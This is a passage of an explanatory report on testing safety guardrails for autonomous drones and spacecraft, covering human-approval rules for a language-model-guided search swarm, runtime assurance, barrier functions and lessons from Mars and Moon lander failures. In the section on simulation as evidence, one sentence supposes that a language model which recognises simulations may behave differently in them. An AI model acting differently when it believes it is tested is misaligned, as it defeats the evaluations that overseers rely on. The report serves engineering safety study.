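| Entropy | 1.6 bits | 2.3 bits |

If one strategy is clearly best in the simulations, a drone may follow it or switch to it, but needs a person's approval to abandon it. If no strategy is clearly best, the drone may switch among the leading ones as long as it informs the operator.

A convincing clue multiplies the probability of the strategy it supports by up to about 1.8, and the program then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 1. If the drones find the missing child's red hat in a lake when the regional search is the clear favourite, the probability of the waterways strategy rises from 0.12 to about 0.20 (0.216/1.096). The regional search still leads with 0.59, so one misread clue cannot redirect the swarm unless a person approves the change.

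The other guardrails are:

- a comparison of costs and benefits, so that a drone may make a two-minute detour to a red object in a tree but must refer an expensive one;
- three language-model advisers that examine a plan for safety, ethical and legal problems, and pass it to a person if they cannot agree;
- human oversight, both when the system makes a decision and while it carries it out;
- a hard safety envelope, with limits on height, distance, area and battery reserve that no reasoning can override.

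The researchers tested CAIRN in simulation with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In their example, seven drones searched for a girl near a lake. The drones ignored a pair of spectacles, inspected a red object that proved irrelevant, and found her hat at the shoreline. The operator then approved a switch to the waterways strategy, and a drone found the girl by the lake.

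The system behaved as expected, but the paper gives no rate of wrong decisions and does not compare missions with and without the guardrails. The team placed the clues and set most of the probabilities by hand. The simulator also left out collision avoidance, and the team was still preparing CAIRN for real drones. A stronger test would plant misleading clues and count how many bad plans each guardrail stops. The three advisers need particular attention because advisers built on the same language model may overlook the same problem.

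This kind of guardrail only suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as choosing where to search. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the five stages took roughly two and a half to four minutes. Avoiding a wire requires a much faster response, so the safety envelope works independently of the language model.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

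In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At the instructor's third call to recover, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks commands during operation and overrides the dangerous ones.

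The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to Sha (2001). It combines a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. In the F-16, the capable controller was the pilot. In the search drone, it might be a neural network, and the backup might be a short program that makes the drone brake and hover.

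The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed, which may be before the system breaks any rule, as with the wingman that was closing too fast. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of safe states, from which the controller can keep following the rules indefinitely. For the drone, the stopping formula gives the boundary of the safe set. At 10 m/s, the drone needs 3 metres for the delay, 12.5 for braking and 6 for range error, so the backup must take over when a wire is 21.5 metres away. At 5 m/s, the backup can take over as late as about 10.6 metres from the wire.

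The guarantee depends only on the monitor and the backup, so engineers can retrain the neural network without verifying either again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A controller that keeps triggering the backup may be safe but never finish a mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes most existing monitors because they check for collisions but not whether the vehicle can still complete its route within its remaining budget.

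Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the safe region is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the backup take over too early. Their method does the heavy calculation before the mission and lets the decision module choose among several backups as conditions change. They tested it in a simple simulation, a detailed one and on a real ground robot. The method kept the robot safe under injected faults, and each decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

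A monitor is also software that can fail. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) discusses monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. It describes three kinds of evidence for trusting these monitors: a proof that the generated code was correct, tests that it stayed within its time and memory limits, and tests that it did not crash.

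Simulation can help a monitor estimate risk, as well as set its limits. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the accident rate by multiplying how often a threat arises by the probability that each safeguard fails in the current conditions. Suppose the drone meets two wires an hour, its software misses 10 per cent of them, and the operator misses 20 per cent of those the software misses. The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions an hour. If the software misses 50 per cent of wires in simulated rain, the expected rate in rain is 0.2 an hour. A guardrail could send the drone home when the rate reaches 0.1.

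In 600 runs of a driving simulator, Hartsell and colleagues found that the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. But the multiplication assumes that safeguards fail independently. An operator who watches the same rain-blurred video may miss every wire the software misses, which would make the drone's rate 1 an hour instead of 0.2.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

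Simplex replaces the main controller completely. A control barrier function makes the smallest change that keeps a command safe. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and in the simplest version they require

ḣ ≥ −k·h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive number. The condition lets the system approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary h may not fall at all. For the drone, h could be its height minus 3 metres. With k = 0.5 per second, it may descend at 3 m/s from a height of 9 metres, at 1 m/s from 5 metres, and not at all from 3. If the main controller requests a faster descent, the filter substitutes the fastest one the condition permits.

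If the rangefinder reads 2 metres too high, the filter still works correctly but uses the wrong height. At a true height of 3 metres, it still permits a descent at 1 m/s, and the drone gradually sinks towards 1 metre. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), most variants of the method assume that the true state is known.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed a version with a margin, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested it on a Segway. The condition is

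ḣ(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the command and ‖u‖ is its size. The function α, for example k·h, increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The terms a and b grow with ε, the largest possible error in the estimate, and are zero when ε is zero. A command must therefore be safe for every true state within ε of the estimate.

If the drone controls its vertical speed directly, the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ −k(h(x̂) − ε). With ε = 2 metres, the drone behaves as if it were 2 metres lower than its estimate. When the rangefinder reads 2 metres too high, the drone stops descending at the correct 3 metres. When the rangefinder is accurate, the drone stops at 5 metres, which may be too high to identify someone on a roof.

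In a simulation by Cosner and colleagues, a Segway's position estimate was wrong by 0.4 metres. The Segway left the safe area after three seconds with the ordinary condition but stayed inside with the margin. Rober, Jia and How found that the size and form of the margin make a large difference when they simulated a quadrotor in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026). Each flight had a constant error in the estimated state. The table shows the results of 1,000 flights past an obstacle with each filter, at the larger of two error levels.

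| Filter | Collisions | Flights that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% |
| Worst-case margin, without that demand on steering | 0% | 0% |
| Margin learned by a neural network | 0% | 0% |

The strictest filter can leave the drone stuck in front of an obstacle, because steering left is safe for only some of its possible positions and steering right is safe only for others. The learned margin avoided this, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

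The researchers then ran a four-legged robot past two obstacles while its position estimate drifted. It avoided them in 7 of 10 runs with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned margin. If the two filters were equally safe, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one, so the robot trials are weaker evidence than the simulations. The team had also set the error limit to cover both the drift and a bias they added on purpose, but on a real mission the error may exceed the limit the engineers chose.

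### Matching the margin to what the camera can see

A fixed error limit is larger than necessary in clear air and may be too small in fog, so the drone should ideally estimate how well it can see during flight. To look for a way to do this, researchers in the A51 project generated images of drones over a city in clear air and in three levels of simulated fog, and ran detection software on them. They also calculated two image-quality scores, BRISQUE and DBCNN, that do not need a clean copy of the image for comparison. Lower scores are better for BRISQUE, and higher scores are better for DBCNN and detection.

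| Conditions | Detection score | BRISQUE | DBCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.974 | 13.3 | 0.618 |
| Light fog | 0.951 | 10.6 | 0.646 |
| Moderate fog | 0.938 | 19.3 | 0.630 |
| Heavy fog | 0.548 | 26.2 | 0.574 |

Both scores show poor image quality in heavy fog, where detection collapses. But both are better in light fog than in clear air, and the DBCNN score is better even in moderate fog. A drone that widened its margins as the DBCNN score fell would fly more cautiously on a clear day than in moderate fog. ASSURE suggests that light fog may smooth the image in a way that improves its BRISQUE score. The four sets also contained different images, which may explain part of the difference.

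According to the project's abstract, such a metric can inform added safety margins. The conclusions are more cautious. They describe the correlation as promising, note that the analysis covered only simulated fog, and recommend more research before a validated score could support FAA rules. A detection score averaged over many images also does not give the distance at which a drone can detect wires, so image quality still has to be converted into metres. If tests showed that a certain image-quality score meant the drone could detect wires only at 20 metres instead of 40, the stopping formula would lower its speed limit from 15.3 to about 9.4 m/s.

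### Limits that are too tight, or fit only the simulator

Every guardrail prevents some missions from being completed. The drone covers a 10-kilometre search pattern in about 11 minutes at 15.3 m/s but needs 17 at 9.7 m/s, which leaves little of a 20-minute battery for descents. If ten guardrails each needlessly interrupt 2 per cent of flights, independently of one another, together they interrupt 18 per cent. Engineers should therefore choose a threshold by plotting failures and unfinished missions together, since minimising failures alone always leads to the tightest limit.

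The threshold may also fit the simulator better than the real drone. Suppose a tailwind that the simulator left out reduces the drone's braking from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s². At the calculated limit of 15.3 m/s, the drone would then need 43.6 metres to stop, which is further than it can see. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) lists turbulence, motor delay and sensor noise among the reasons drone software trained only in simulation often fails on real aircraft. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a small drone that learned by copying an expert flew safely in 41 per cent of simulated runs and 25 per cent of real ones. A second version, trained with deliberate disturbances, was about equally safe in both.

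*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) reports that repeated runs of the same drone test can differ considerably, so even one simulator may not give a stable threshold. Engineers can tune the threshold on one set of scenarios, running each several times, and then check it on scenarios and noise models they did not use for tuning. If a small change in the simulated wind moves the threshold by several metres a second, they need flight measurements before they can set it.

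### When the guardrail is the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, and a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some were blocking one another.

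The checks had worked in smaller outages, but a backlog appears suddenly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a team can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receives 10. If an outage raises that to 50, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes. A simulation of one car with one attentive operator would never show this. Waymo paused its service during the real outage and afterwards gave the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed with less delay.

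Testers therefore have to simulate the guarded system again, with the whole fleet and its operators included. They can replay the old failures from their seeds to confirm that the guardrail prevents them. They also need to train a new search to find new failures, as the ship simulations showed. They have to measure every risk again because a change that lowers one can raise another, as a change in fuel level did in Volkova's testbed.

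These runs should use the exact settings of the real aircraft, because a guardrail can be switched on and still do nothing. PX4 has a function that sends a drone home when it has only enough flight time left to return. For many batteries, the calculation requires the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. If nobody enters it, the function never triggers and gives no warning, and the drone has only a simpler rule based on battery percentage, which ignores its distance from home.

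## How far can a simulated result be trusted?

Mistakes in a simulator carry over to guardrails based on its simulated flights. Some of the best-documented mistakes come from space missions, because engineers can rehearse a Mars landing only in simulation and because agencies and companies often publish the causes of a failure.

### Schiaparelli's saturated sensor

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli hit Mars at about 150 metres a second. ESA had sent it to demonstrate landing technology for a larger mission. In *EXOMARS 2016*, ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traces the crash to a motion sensor that briefly reached its measurement limit.

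Before the flight, engineers used a single program to check whether the lander could meet its landing requirements. It modelled the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters, and ran many descents with randomly varied conditions, an approach called Monte Carlo simulation. Its parachute model left out the disturbances during inflation, when the canopy moves sideways and its area pulses. A separate test bench connected real electronics to a simulated descent, but its parachute model also left out these disturbances. Engineers could not make the bench's motion sensor respond to simulated motion, so they used it only to check the wiring and the signs of the signals, and left it out of tests of the full control loop.

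During the real descent, the error spread through the software in five steps.

1. The parachute opened and the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second. Its rotation exceeded the sensor's limit, and the sensor raised a flag to mark the reading as saturated.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the limit rate. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant a lander almost upside down.
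3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the height, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes a height of −3.9 kilometres.
4. A consistency check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. No check questioned the tilt.
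5. Because the calculated height was below ground, the software released the parachute and shut off the thrusters after three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres.

The engineers believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. If the sensor saturated at 165 degrees a second, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2.5 degrees of false rotation, and a one-second flag would add 165 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen judges that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

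Later simulations reproduced both the lander's swinging and its software's response. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, when engineers gave the false information to a simulated control system, it behaved as the real one had. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had a more detailed parachute model, and in many of its simulated openings the lander rotated faster than the sensor could measure. The inquiry concluded that the engineers should have expected such rotation rates.

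ESA's engineers could probably have seen the crash in their own simulation before launch, even without the better parachute model, if they had measured the flag and inserted a saturated sensor into their simulated descents. They also had a warning, because one of their random runs had produced a rotation above 150 degrees a second. Nobody went on to test how the lander would behave if several conditions were slightly worse.

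The inquiry made 16 recommendations, many of them for the follow-up mission. It called for onboard checks to reject an impossible height, such as one below ground or one that drops 3.7 kilometres in a second. It also called for sensor manufacturers to validate the mathematical models of their products, and for JPL to review the new parachute model.

### A crater rim that looked like a fault

The first Moon lander of the Japanese company ispace crashed on 26 April 2023 because its software rejected a correct reading. ispace (2023) explains that when the lander flew over a crater rim, the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres, so its measured altitude rose sharply. The software had a rejection gate like the one that protects the search drone from a stray laser reading, so it treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the estimated altitude reached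 zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at less than a metre a second until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain on the final route. The company had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, it chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022, and had done its extensive testing for an earlier site on a plain. The simulations used real terrain data, so a rerun along the new route might have been enough to reveal the problem.

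SpaceNews reports that Draper wrote the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame because of the requirements it had set. ispace based its explanation of the crash on flight data and did not describe a later simulation that reproduced it. For the next mission, ispace changed the software and widened the range of landing simulations.

### Ingenuity's lost image

NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity survived a mismatch between its camera images and their time stamps on Mars. Its navigation software estimated motion from accelerations and rotation rates, then corrected the estimate with 30 camera images a second. It used each image's time stamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that about 54 seconds into the sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, one image went missing and every later image carried an inaccurate time stamp.

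At 4 metres a second, the helicopter moved about 13 centimetres between images. If the time stamps were off by one image, each predicted position was off by about 13 centimetres. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target.

NASA credits a generous stability margin, which allowed for errors in timing. A late correction can push at the wrong point in a swing, and if it is late enough, each swing becomes larger than the last. Engineers often express the extra delay that a control loop can absorb as

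τ = φ/ω

Here ω is the frequency at which a correction passes around the loop without growing or shrinking, and φ is the additional lag at that frequency that would make the loop unstable. With invented values of φ = 0.8 radians and ω = 6 radians a second, the loop tolerates about 0.13 seconds of extra delay, or the time taken by four images. Ingenuity's error was more complicated than a pure delay, so this formula alone would not have predicted its flight.

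Another design choice helped Ingenuity land. The team wanted smooth, continuous motion estimates in the last part of the descent, so the helicopter stopped using its camera there. Although meant for a different purpose, this also took the bad time stamps out of the control loop, and the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled out before it touched down.

NASA's account does not specify which timing faults the team had simulated before the flight. The team later suspected that taking 13-megapixel colour photographs had overloaded the processor, according to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021). The next two flights took no colour photographs, and a software update was meant to detect and correct incorrect time stamps. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) used a timing model to work out a plausible way the software could have lost an image.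 The model needed extra assumptions about how the software schedules tasks, so it does not establish that the image was lost that way.

The team knew that Ingenuity's software assumed flat ground, which could make it fly in the wrong direction over slopes. According to NASA, before a flight over uneven ground, the team simulated the likely effects and chose the route and settings to reduce them. Navigation errors still ended Ingenuity's last flight, in 2024. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, they made it land at high sideways speed, which probably snapped the rotor blades.

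### Three spacecraft in 2025

On 6 March 2025, the US company Intuitive Machines' second Moon lander touched down near the south pole and ended up on its side. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reports three causes: noise and distortion in the laser altimeter, difficult terrain and light, and poorly tuned crater recognition. The lander navigated with images that an orbiter had taken from 100 kilometres up, which did not show how craters look from lower altitudes in polar light. For its next lander, the company added altimeters of different types and a speed sensor that does not depend on light. It also tested the altimeters more harshly and used photographs from the failed landing to improve crater recognition.

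ispace's second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, after its laser rangefinder delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and found no error in how the rangefinder was mounted. It concluded that the device had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software fixes from the first mission had worked. A simulation that fixed the previous failure therefore gave no protection against a weak sensor.

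ispace expected new sensors and more testing to add up to 1.5 billion yen, about $10 million, to the cost of its next two missions. An outside review followed, which ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) summarises. The reviewers recommended more resources for testing, a better process for choosing suppliers, and better design and validation of the software that detects and handles faults.

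The third case is Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million NASA orbiter that lost contact a day after its launch in February 2025. Its software pointed the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that, according to a NASA review panel, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin had not properly tested the pointing software. Mission managers might have corrected the pointing, but other software faults made this difficult and then impossible.

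### What the failures have in common

The table lists the problem in each mission and a test that might have exposed it.

| Mission | What went wrong | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | A saturation flag lasted too long | Measure the flag, then simulate a saturated sensor |
| Ingenuity, sixth flight | Time stamps slipped after a lost image | Drop one image before it reaches the real image software |
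| ispace, first lander | The software rejected a true jump in altitude | Rerun the landing with the new route's terrain |
| Intuitive Machines, second lander | The altimeter was noisy and craters looked unfamiliar | Test the altimeter in flight-like conditions and simulate low-altitude images |
| ispace, second lander | The rangefinder gave valid readings too late | Measure the real rangefinder's performance |
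| Lunar Trailblazer | The panels turned away from the Sun | Run the pointing software with a simulated Sun |

Most of these tests use simple disturbances, but the disturbances have to reach the right software. A simulator that gives Ingenuity's navigation program finished images with perfect time stamps would not test the part that failed. The rangefinder is different, because simulation cannot reveal that a device is weaker than its specification. Somebody has to measure the device's actual performance and put the result into the simulator.

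Several failures also arose from the way working parts interacted. Schiaparelli's radar measured the right distance, and ispace's altimeter measured the right height. Ingenuity's later images showed the ground correctly but had the wrong timestamps. Testing each sensor alone would not have revealed these problems.

Software meant to handle faults often made matters worse. ispace's gate excluded the good sensor, Schiaparelli's software kept the bad estimate, and Lunar Trailblazer's fault management took many wrong actions. In *Landing is only the beginning*, Kelso (2026), a former Space Shuttle flight director, argues that designers should decide early how a lander will recognise a faulty sensor and continue with another. Kelso also warns that engine dust can disturb several optical sensors at once in the last tens of metres of descent. A simulation that fails only one sensor at a time would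 not reproduce this.

These six cases are known because something went wrong, so engineers cannot use them to estimate what share of real faults a simulator can reproduce. To measure that share, they could collect every fault in a fleet's flight records, recreate the conditions of each in the simulator, and count how many recur. If a simulator reproduced 30 of 40 recorded faults, the estimate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 59 to 87 per cent. The ten faults it failed to reproduce would be more useful than the percentage, because they would show engineers what to add to the simulator. But the count would exclude faults that the fleet had never encountered.

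### Checking a simulator against recorded flights

Validating a simulator means checking how closely it matches the real system for a stated purpose. Engineers can start by running the simulation with the motor commands and wind recorded during a real flight, then comparing the simulated path with the real one.

Suppose the simulated search drone brakes at 4 m/s² and the real one at 3 m/s². Their positions differ by half a metre after one second and by 2 metres after two. This difference grows with the square of the time, which suggests an error in acceleration. Over a whole flight, such errors accumulate until the two paths barely resemble each other, so engineers often restart the simulated drone from the recorded position every few seconds.

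They also need to check the ranges the simulator predicts. If a range should contain 95 per cent of stopping distances, about 5 real flights in 100 should fall outside it. If 20 do, the simulator underestimates how much the drone's stopping distance varies. As with a guardrail's threshold, they have to use different flights for this check than for tuning.

Replaying recorded sensor data tests the perception software instead of the vehicle model. The University of York's *Using simulation* describes the ACTIONS project, which ran real satellite images of Oregon through the hardware and software of a satellite meant to detect wildfires. The images arrived every five seconds, so engineers could check whether the processor kept up. They then compared the alerts and their locations with the known fires.

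Recorded images were enough for the satellite because its decisions did not affect what it observed next. The search drone's decisions affect what its sensors record, so replaying recorded data is not enough to validate its simulator.

### Comparing software with hardware

Engineers can find errors in timing and electronics by running the same scenario on an ordinary computer and then with flight hardware. They keep the simulated wind, terrain and random seed the same, so any difference comes from the hardware, its connections or its timing. The processor tests of Hobbs and colleagues' satellite exposed errors this way.

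Astrobotic's *Integrated Griffin-1 Simulation Sticks the Landing* describes a larger setup for a Moon lander. The company ran the flight software on engineering models of the flight electronics and connected them to a simulated descent. An engineering model of the lander's radio linked them to mission control, so operators could practise the landing. But the simulation supplied the sensor readings and valve responses. A successful run therefore showed that the software and procedures worked with simulated sensors and valves, and could not show that a real sensor would behave like the simulated one.

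Schiaparelli's bench had the same limitation. Its motion sensor was real, but nothing stimulated it during the simulated descent. After the crash, engineers tested how that type of sensor behaved beyond its measuring range and found that it worked as designed. Such a test before launch could have revealed how long the flag lasted. For the search drone, engineers could mount the rangefinder above moving water, record when it loses the reflection, and add that pattern to the simulator.

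Comparing software with the model it was based on is a weak check, since both can contain the same error. Schiaparelli's software contained a sign error that a subcontractor had copied from the model of the control algorithm. The error did no harm, because the size of the false rotation mattered more than its direction, but a test that compared the software with that model would have missed it.

### Matching failure rates as well as averages

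A simulator can match the average flight and still be badly wrong about how often failures occur. Suppose a drone's closest distance to a person averages 6 metres in both simulation and reality, and any distance below 3 metres counts as a failure. The standard deviation is 1 metre in the simulator but 2 metres in reality. If the distances follow a Gaussian distribution, the simulated drone fails in about 0.13 per cent of flights and the real one in about 6.7 per cent, roughly 50 times as often.

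Comparing simulated and real failure rates directly takes many real flights. If the drone fails in 4 per cent of simulated flights and in 2 of 50 real ones, the rates match, but 2 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

Engineers can learn more by making failures common in both the simulator and real flights. For example, they could add a two-metre offset to the rangefinder and descend over a dummy in an empty field. If the simulator predicts a 40 per cent failure rate and 20 of 50 real descents fail, the true rate probably lies between 26 and 55 per cent. This tests the simulator much better than rare failures would, because the uncertainty is smaller relative to the failure rate, but it covers only the added fault. Engineers can also compare the distributions of simulated and real safety margins, which uses information from every flight, not just the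 failures.

### How large the gap can be

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. Schiaparelli shows why a single overall number for this gap can mislead. The table compares what the engineers expected with what happened.

| Quantity | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the parachute opened | Mach 1.88 to 2.07 | About Mach 2.05 |
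| Time from firing the parachute to peak load | About 1 second | About 1 second |
| Place of impact or landing | Inside the predicted area | Close to its centre |
| Rotation after the parachute opened | Below the sensor's limit | Above it |
| Estimated orientation | Close to the truth | Wrong by about 165 degrees |

The simulator correctly predicted where the lander would come down and how fast it would be flying when the parachute opened. A score based only on position and speed up to that point would have been very high, but it would have left out the lander's rotation, which mattered most.

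The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the software being tested. In the experiment with two versions of a small drone that learned by copying an expert, the first version failed about 1.3 times as often in reality as in simulation. The second, which was trained with deliberate disturbances, did about equally well in both.

A designer who multiplied every simulated failure rate by 1.3 would therefore have corrected the result for the first version and made the second look worse than it was. The factor might also be far too small for a controller that relies on a detail the simulator gets wrong. After a major software change, engineers have to measure the gap between simulated and real failure rates again, even if the simulator stays the same.

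### Evidence of safety, or a way to find faults?

On one view, simulation is evidence that a system is safe, and for some missions there is little other evidence. According to the University of York's guidance, simulation is vital for assuring spacecraft because engineers cannot test them in space before launch and can rarely recover them afterwards. Random simulation with many varied inputs was standard practice when Schiaparelli flew, and Tolker-Nielsen notes that NASA used the same approach. Simulation is also needed for drones, because measuring how often one descends on swimmers in real flights would endanger people.

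The opposing view is that simulation can find faults but cannot show that a system has none. When a simulated run ends in a crash, engineers can check the cause in the software or with a real test, but a simulated success depends on every model that contributed to it. Tolker-Nielsen makes this point about the parachute, warning that a single unrepresentative model can make the results of thousands of random runs meaningless.

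The disagreement turns on the conditions that the simulator leaves out. Let u be the share of real missions that meet such a condition, q the probability of failure in those missions, and p the probability of failure in the rest. The overall failure rate is

P = (1 − u)p + uq

Suppose simulation correctly shows that the probability of failure under the modelled conditions is one in a million. If one mission in a thousand meets an unmodelled condition and half of those fail, the overall probability of failure is about one in 2,000. More simulated flights would make the first estimate more precise but would barely change the overall probability. If the system is a language model that recognises simulations, the first estimate may also be wrong, because the model may behave differently in them.

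Only real missions can put an upper limit on u, the probability that a flight meets a condition the simulation doesn't model. By the rule of three, u could still be as high as 5 per cent after 60 real flights without an unmodelled condition. Someone would also have to examine each flight closely enough to notice any such condition.

Real tests can mislead too. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test for Schiaparelli, but the inquiry found that it would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. The inquiry also judged that if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses. The mission's success would then have seemed to confirm an incorrect parachute model.

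Simulation is stronger evidence when engineers state what it covers and check the parts that matter most against reality. Sofia and colleagues take a similar approach to military systems. They call for simulation-based testing early in the design, but also for tests against adversaries by 2027 and trials of the full engineering cycle under realistic operating conditions by 2030.

Engineers can also use simulation to find the boundary between success and failure without knowing how likely each condition is. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommends varying each influential quantity by a set amount, measuring its effect, and then combining the worst values expected in flight. Suppose haze cuts the range at which the drone detects wires to 30 metres, leaving 24 after the allowance for range error. For the drone's usual speed of 10 metres a second, the stopping formula gives these distances.

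| Condition | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Normal: 0.3 s delay, braking at 4 m/s² | 15.5 m |
| Delay rises to 0.5 s | 17.5 m |
| Braking falls to 3 m/s² | 19.7 m |
| A tailwind raises the speed to 12 m/s | 21.6 m |
| All three changes together | 30.0 m |

A drone might be able to stop in time if it is moving faster than expected, braking less strongly or processing images more slowly, but not if all three happen together. If each occurred independently in 1 per cent of simulated flights, the combination would appear in about one flight in a million, and a tester might never see it. A storm could cause all three at once, because the wind would push the drone forward and weaken its braking while rain made the images slower to process.

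## What do authorities require, and what counts as enough evidence?

Once engineers know how fast the search drone can fly and still stop for a wire, they need permission to fly it. Whoever gives permission has to decide how much of the simulated evidence to believe. Nearly all official documents require testing and some require simulation, but very few state what failure rate is acceptable.

### US military rules

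The testing guidebook that the Department of Defense published in September 2025 is advice, not a directive, according to its introduction. It recommends extensive simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail as an opponent would. It also recommends combining live, virtual and constructive tests. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, simulated people operate simulated equipment. For the search drone, these could be descents over a dummy in a field, an operator approving simulated descents from a desk, and thousands of overnight runs with a simulated operator.

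The guidebook's process is to break a mission into parts, test them repeatedly and accumulate the evidence. Ten thousand constructive runs and ten live flights should not be counted as 10,010 flights, because all the constructive runs share the simulator's errors.

Some of the policies the guidebook explains are binding. DoD Instruction 5000.61 requires the department to verify and validate every simulation that supports its decisions, and to accredit it, which means officially deciding that it is good enough for a specific intended use. A simulator accredited for the drone's braking would therefore need a separate accreditation before anyone could cite it on radio gaps. Separate accreditation matters because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. Schiaparelli's simulator predicted the lander's position well but its rotation badly.

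The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) is also binding. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and to some less autonomous weapons. The search drone is unarmed, but the guidebook advises developers of all autonomous systems to follow the same principles.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The directive requires realistic tests, including an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testers must also confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", so whoever writes those requirements largely decides what counts as robust.

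If a system is changed after its first operational tests, the directive requires testers to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. New operating states need their own tests, and programming the search drone to hover after two seconds of silence would create such a state. Changing how the drone moves between states could mean repeating operational tests on the whole system.

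Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes degraded communications, jamming, decoys and spoofing (false signals that deceive a receiver). Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it could not engage targets that an operator had not already selected. A tester can check this by cutting the link just before a target appears. The directive has no equally definite rule on failure rates. Its stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but this does not establish how much testing is enough.

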